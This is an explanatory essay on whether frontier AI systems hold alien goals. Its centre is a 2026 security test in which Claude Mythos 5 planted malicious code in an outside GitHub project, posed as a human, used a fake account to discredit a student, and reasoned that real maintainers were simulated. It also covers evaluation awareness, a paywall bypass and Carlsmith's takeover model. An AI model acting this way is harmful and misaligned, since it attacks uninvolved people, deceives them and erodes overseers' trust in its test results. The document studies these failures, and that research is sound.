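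*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle the question, because it groups questions by how long the models reasoned, and models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers still had a larger share of random errors, although they were about as accurate. Difficulty alone therefore probably doesn't explain the randomness, but the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and need different remedies.

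Some random errors are easy to reduce by averaging. The average of 16 independent answers has a sixteenth of the variance of a single answer and the same bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. They note that averaging is often impossible for actions in the real world, and the quarry machine couldn't average over repeated attempts to dam a river.

An incoherent machine also poses a different risk from one that skilfully pursues a strange goal. If the quarry machine sometimes tipped gravel into the river for no reason, it could flood the town, but it would not try to stop people from clearing the gravel away. A machine that consistently pursued the river's water for its furnaces might try to stop them. Step 4 of the argument, on who prevails in a conflict, applies mainly to the machine with the consistent goal, because random actions tend to undo one another.

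The study's tasks make it hard to say how likely the second machine is. Each task had a right answer or a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. A model trained toward the wrong target would have an additional bias that greater capability would not remove. Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias would eventually account for most of the error, because a more capable model would make fewer random mistakes in pursuing that target.

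## How frontier AI systems behave in tests and in use

Most of the systems in these experiments played small games or answered questionnaires, so they could hardly affect anyone outside the laboratory. Frontier models now spend hours on tasks that involve writing software and using the internet, so they can affect strangers. If any of them has an alien goal, it might show in how the model acts when a task goes badly.

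### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can break into computer systems. AISI told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

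The instructions also mistakenly ruled out the route that the designers had meant the model to take, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which reports Anthropic's findings. Mythos 5 first tried methods within the rules, and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It decided to plant harmful code in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to people who had nothing to do with the test.

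Mythos 5 submitted the code and wrote to the project's maintainers, pretending to be human. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned them that the code was malicious. The model then tried to discredit Demir using a second fake account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. A maintainer rejected the code, and Mythos 5 was still arguing when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but calls the incident serious. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

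In August UK AISI reported that models had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of the test. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 9 of its 43 runs.

Anyone who has read the instructions can see that Mythos 5 was trying to get the flag, because that was its task. The maintainers could not have known this. They saw a stranger pressing them to accept some code, and would hardly have guessed that the stranger wanted a piece of data on a practice network in Britain. But Demir could see what the code would do, and the maintainer could reject it, without either of them knowing the goal.

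### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI and Anthropic each replayed the incident many times, without access to the real internet, to find out whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainers were real.

A long task can produce more text than a model can consider at once, so the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

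After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, but it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would often come from the user or developer instead, and that the model might have followed it more often if it had.

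Six of the seven models compared showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the result depends partly on the question. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear in only three of them.

Mythos 5 looked easier to stop in Anthropic's replays, at least early on. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was well under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" explains why it rarely stopped.

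The two sets of results may differ because of timing. AISI's replays began when the code was ready to submit, and according to Anthropic's figures, new information has little effect by then. The kind of edit may also matter. Anthropic put the worry into the model's own reasoning, while AISI added facts to the model's notes and left the model to draw the conclusion.

Either way, Mythos 5 behaved like the quarry machine that looks for a way round the fence. When the permitted routes failed, it found another, and when Demir got in the way, it tried to discredit him. A fixed routine would not have done that. But the momentum fits poorly with a simple description of the model as an agent that pursues the flag and prefers not to hurt anyone, because a stable preference against hurting people should count for as much late in the attack as early on.

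### Convenient conclusions

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 were for the maintainer being simulated. If Mythos 5 had just misread the evidence, we would expect it to make mistakes in both directions.

The most common argument relied on a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 treated this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another argument was that the exercise must have a solution and the other ways in were blocked, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This is circular because it assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In some answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the year was in fact 2026.

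Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Training may have favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish, but AISI doesn't have the training information it would need to check this. If so, the failure has something in common with goal misgeneralization in the coin game.

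The models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

### A hundred simulated exercises

One incident could be a fluke, so AISI also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each model had an approved target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the most common reason.

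| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
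| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might find that an attack would work. The rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may be part of the reason. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in about three quarters of its runs.

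All of these exercises were computer security tasks that called for attacks, so they are poor evidence of how often a model would attack outsiders while booking flights or writing a report.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in these exercises. They also did better in Anthropic's replays, where Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack no more than 13 per cent of the time. The newer models may have better motives, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of AISI's exercises, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

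Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of all tests, it will misbehave in 5 per cent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 0.5 per cent of them. The successor will look ten times safer in testing, even though both models misbehave equally often in real use.

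Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in tests than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought no real people were involved, in which case its 32 per cent attack rate overstates how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such conduct seriously. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while attacking real people, and OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of a sample of its internal use.

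In November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, which included an examination of the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, all earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. If a model did so, its suspicions would not distort the results, but the 43 per cent figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 often does not.

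### Reading a model's aims

These figures for the Claude models illustrate how much researchers can now read inside a model. An investigator with tools for interpreting the network's internal activity goes through each transcript, and a judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means there was no sign of the state being looked for. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or more mean they were linked to a particular choice. This is a step towards the running record of beliefs and wants that Chalmers hopes for, because it connects an internal state with an action.

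The method is still far from producing a list of a model's goals. The judge scores states that researchers have defined in advance, such as awareness of being tested, so the method misses inexpressible goals, as the preference questionnaires do.

Some researchers have stopped trying to fully explain how these networks work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind moved to more modest projects that it could check against today's models. One influence was Anthropic's work on test awareness in an earlier Claude model, where directly adjusting the network's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods.

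The most widely used evidence about a model's aims is its chain of thought, the readable reasoning that many models write out before they act. AISI could hardly have investigated the July incident without it. But the model under investigation produces this text, which may leave out or misdescribe what drives the behaviour. Anthropic found that its transcript-review program would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the company's own incidents, because the reasoning made the action sound acceptable.

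Sometimes a model's reasoning is hard to read. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published transcripts in which an OpenAI model used words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in ways that made no ordinary sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith got a "fairly creepy" impression of a "strange, alien mind" from them, but considers it an open question what they mean. The odd wording makes it harder to tell what the model's goal is, but it isn't in itself evidence that the goal is odd. The words may be a private shorthand for ordinary thoughts, much as AlphaGo's strangest move was part of an ordinary attempt to win.

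### The argument from alien drives

Carlsmith mentions the transcripts in a late-2025 essay that responds to the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the training companies use reinforces whatever leads to highly rewarded behaviour, so a system ends up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce that behaviour. In a more powerful system, or in unfamiliar situations, the same drives lead to outcomes its makers never intended.

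The book then argues that at least one of so many drives is likely to be open-ended. A little more matter or energy would always satisfy that drive slightly better, so the system would never have enough. Such a superintelligence would have a reason to take over the world and the ability to do so. It would then turn the world into something worth almost nothing by human standards.

Carlsmith doubts the first step. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any training in how to behave, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, and training can build on them. Evolution, by contrast, could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. Researchers who look inside models also often find representations that people recognise, though Carlsmith admits that these may be the easiest to find.

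Carlsmith accepts that an AI can know what honesty means without wanting to be honest. He claims only that an AI that starts with human concepts is more likely to develop motives built from those concepts.

He also complains that pessimists use evidence selectively. They treat each case of bizarre behaviour as a sign that AI is hard to control, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour in new situations as a sign that it is easy. That seems fair, but if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to gain from doing otherwise, even a great deal of good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act with more power.

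### Misbehaviour and its motives

Carlsmith's most direct evidence is a survey of what had gone wrong by late 2025. AI systems had deceived people and resisted being shut down in tests, mostly for reasons that people could follow, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a character. A few may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone against its makers to pursue a goal that seemed truly strange, but he warned that this "could change fast".

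The July 2026 incident fits this description. So do four others, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each case the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. In most of those transcripts the model had no chance to do anything similar, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate.

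Anthropic had reached a similar view of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the company reported that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles to a task, even though it seemed to be Anthropic's best-aligned model so far. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the worst acts of early versions were attempts to do what users had asked by unwanted means, and did not serve a hidden goal. In an internal statistics project, a Claude model got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia. Nobody had asked it to, but the motive was just as plain, because the figures were useful for the project.

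Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, coached whistleblowers and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A model that mislabels transcripts for this purpose seems to have a goal beyond its assigned task. But wanting to influence an outcome is a familiar human motive, and goals that people could easily state would explain all four behaviours.

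Carlsmith's observation therefore still held in late 2026. It is weaker evidence against alien goals than it may seem, because investigators explain behavior using concepts they already have. If a model acted on an inexpressible goal, they would probably attribute the action to a mistake or one of the random errors that Hägele and colleagues measured. A capable model with an alien goal might also wait to act on it, and its record would then look much like that of a model whose only goal was to do its assigned work.

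### Strange motives that may be tolerable

Carlsmith questions the first step, but he thinks it quite plausible that AI motives would look very strange if we really understood them. His main reply is that these motives may not have to be human-like. People can rely on image-recognition programs for many purposes, even though the programs make mistakes that no person would make. For him, the important question is whether a system behaves safely in the situations it actually encounters.

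How much strangeness people can tolerate in an AI depends on what kind they want to build. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI whose values are so good that people could safely let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI with slightly wrong values could be disastrous, and that current methods are not good enough to make a safe one. He would rather build "corrigible" AI, which may have imperfect motives but follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, such as by resisting shutdown or seizing power.

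Carlsmith lists four things that determine whether an AI goes rogue:

- satisfaction, or how content it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue
- ambition, or how much it wants the power it could gain
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt
- inhibition, or how strongly it objects to the act itself

Suppose an AI values its ordinary work at 4, taking control of the world at 10 and failing in the attempt at −20. With a 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so the AI keeps working. With a 99 per cent chance, an attempt is worth 9.7, much more than work. If the AI objects to the act strongly enough to lower that value by 8, the attempt is worth only 1.7, and the AI keeps working.

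Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange drives will have at least some ambition. Carlsmith replies that some ambition is enough to motivate a takeover only if almost nothing deters the AI. People can make a takeover harder by limiting what an AI can do, and they can try to strengthen its inhibitions. He also doubts that an AI must have many drives, since it might end up fixed on a single one.

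An inhibition works differently from a goal. An agent with the goal of reducing the number of lies might tell one lie to prevent five, while an agent that refuses to lie won't tell that one, even if it will tell five later as a result. Carlsmith wants AI systems to treat instructions as the second agent treats lying, by checking whether each action follows them. Such an AI would let people switch it off, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards. It could still work towards a distant result if asked, without wanting that result for its own sake.

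Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful AI would not stay inconsistent. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out, for example by paying for a series of swaps that leaves it where it began, so a very capable agent should come to pursue one consistent set of goals. Carlsmith doubts this, because an agent that refuses to lie today and again tomorrow can be consistent on each occasion. Even if refusing puts the agent at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be too small to matter, just as energy and charm usually help a person's career more than perfectly consistent preferences do.

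### What Carlsmith concedes

Companies will want some AI systems to work for years toward goals such as building a profitable business. These systems will have some reason to seek power, and their inhibitions against acts such as lying will make it harder for them to succeed. An AI that refuses to lie may still find a way to take control without lying. If it has very many ways to gain power, a list of forbidden acts will probably miss one. Carlsmith points out that this problem would remain even if the AI's ideas of right and wrong were entirely human.

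Strangeness makes things worse because people can't easily predict how a strange inhibition will apply to a new case. His reply also doesn't help with an AI that fakes good behaviour during training. He thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AI systems with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power "seems extremely dangerous". He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work, mainly for systems of intermediate ability. If people had to rely on such systems, he would want them to use the systems' help to move quickly to something safer. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, but was speaking only for himself.

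The July incident is a small-scale test of Carlsmith's idea. Mythos 5 had something like the right inhibition, since when asked, it would usually say that attacking a real person was wrong, once it had a few facts. But during the task it got around the prohibition by deciding that the person wasn't real. Carlsmith worries that an AI will find an action its rules don't cover, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have found a belief that put its action outside the rules. Rewording the rules wouldn't prevent that, because the model can agree with them and still believe they don't apply.

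The newer Claude models are more encouraging. If they hold back because they object to the act, Carlsmith's approach may be working, at least in this kind of task. But they might be holding back because they suspect a test, in which case their inhibitions could be as weak as those of Mythos 5.

### An ordinary goal pursued badly

Mythos 5 had about as ordinary a goal as an AI can have, but it still caused trouble for a software project whose maintainers did not know about the test. The five-step argument does not imply that only an AI with an unintelligible goal can matter to people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents. It had not found an alien goal in any of them.

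Evidence that today's models have human-like aims does not show that they are harmless. A person who badly wants to pass an exam may cheat, even though wanting to pass is normal. Carlsmith argues that the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as well to a system with perfect long-term values, because power would be useful to it too. People might welcome what it did with that power, but they would still have lost control.

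The incident provides much less evidence about the later steps of the argument. It modestly supports step 3, since pursuing the flag led the model to interfere with other people's property. It doesn't support step 4, because the model lost. A student read the code, a maintainer said no, and the fake accounts persuaded nobody. A model with the same goal and more skill at deception might have succeeded.

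People would find it harder to respond to an AI whose goal they couldn't understand. AISI knew that Mythos 5 was trying to get the flag, so it could work out that a mistake in the instructions had closed the intended route. It could also expect that the model would have no reason to keep bothering the maintainers once it had the flag. If the model had been pursuing a goal that nobody could state, the maintainers could still have refused its code, but AISI would not have known which route to reopen or what would be enough to make the model stop.
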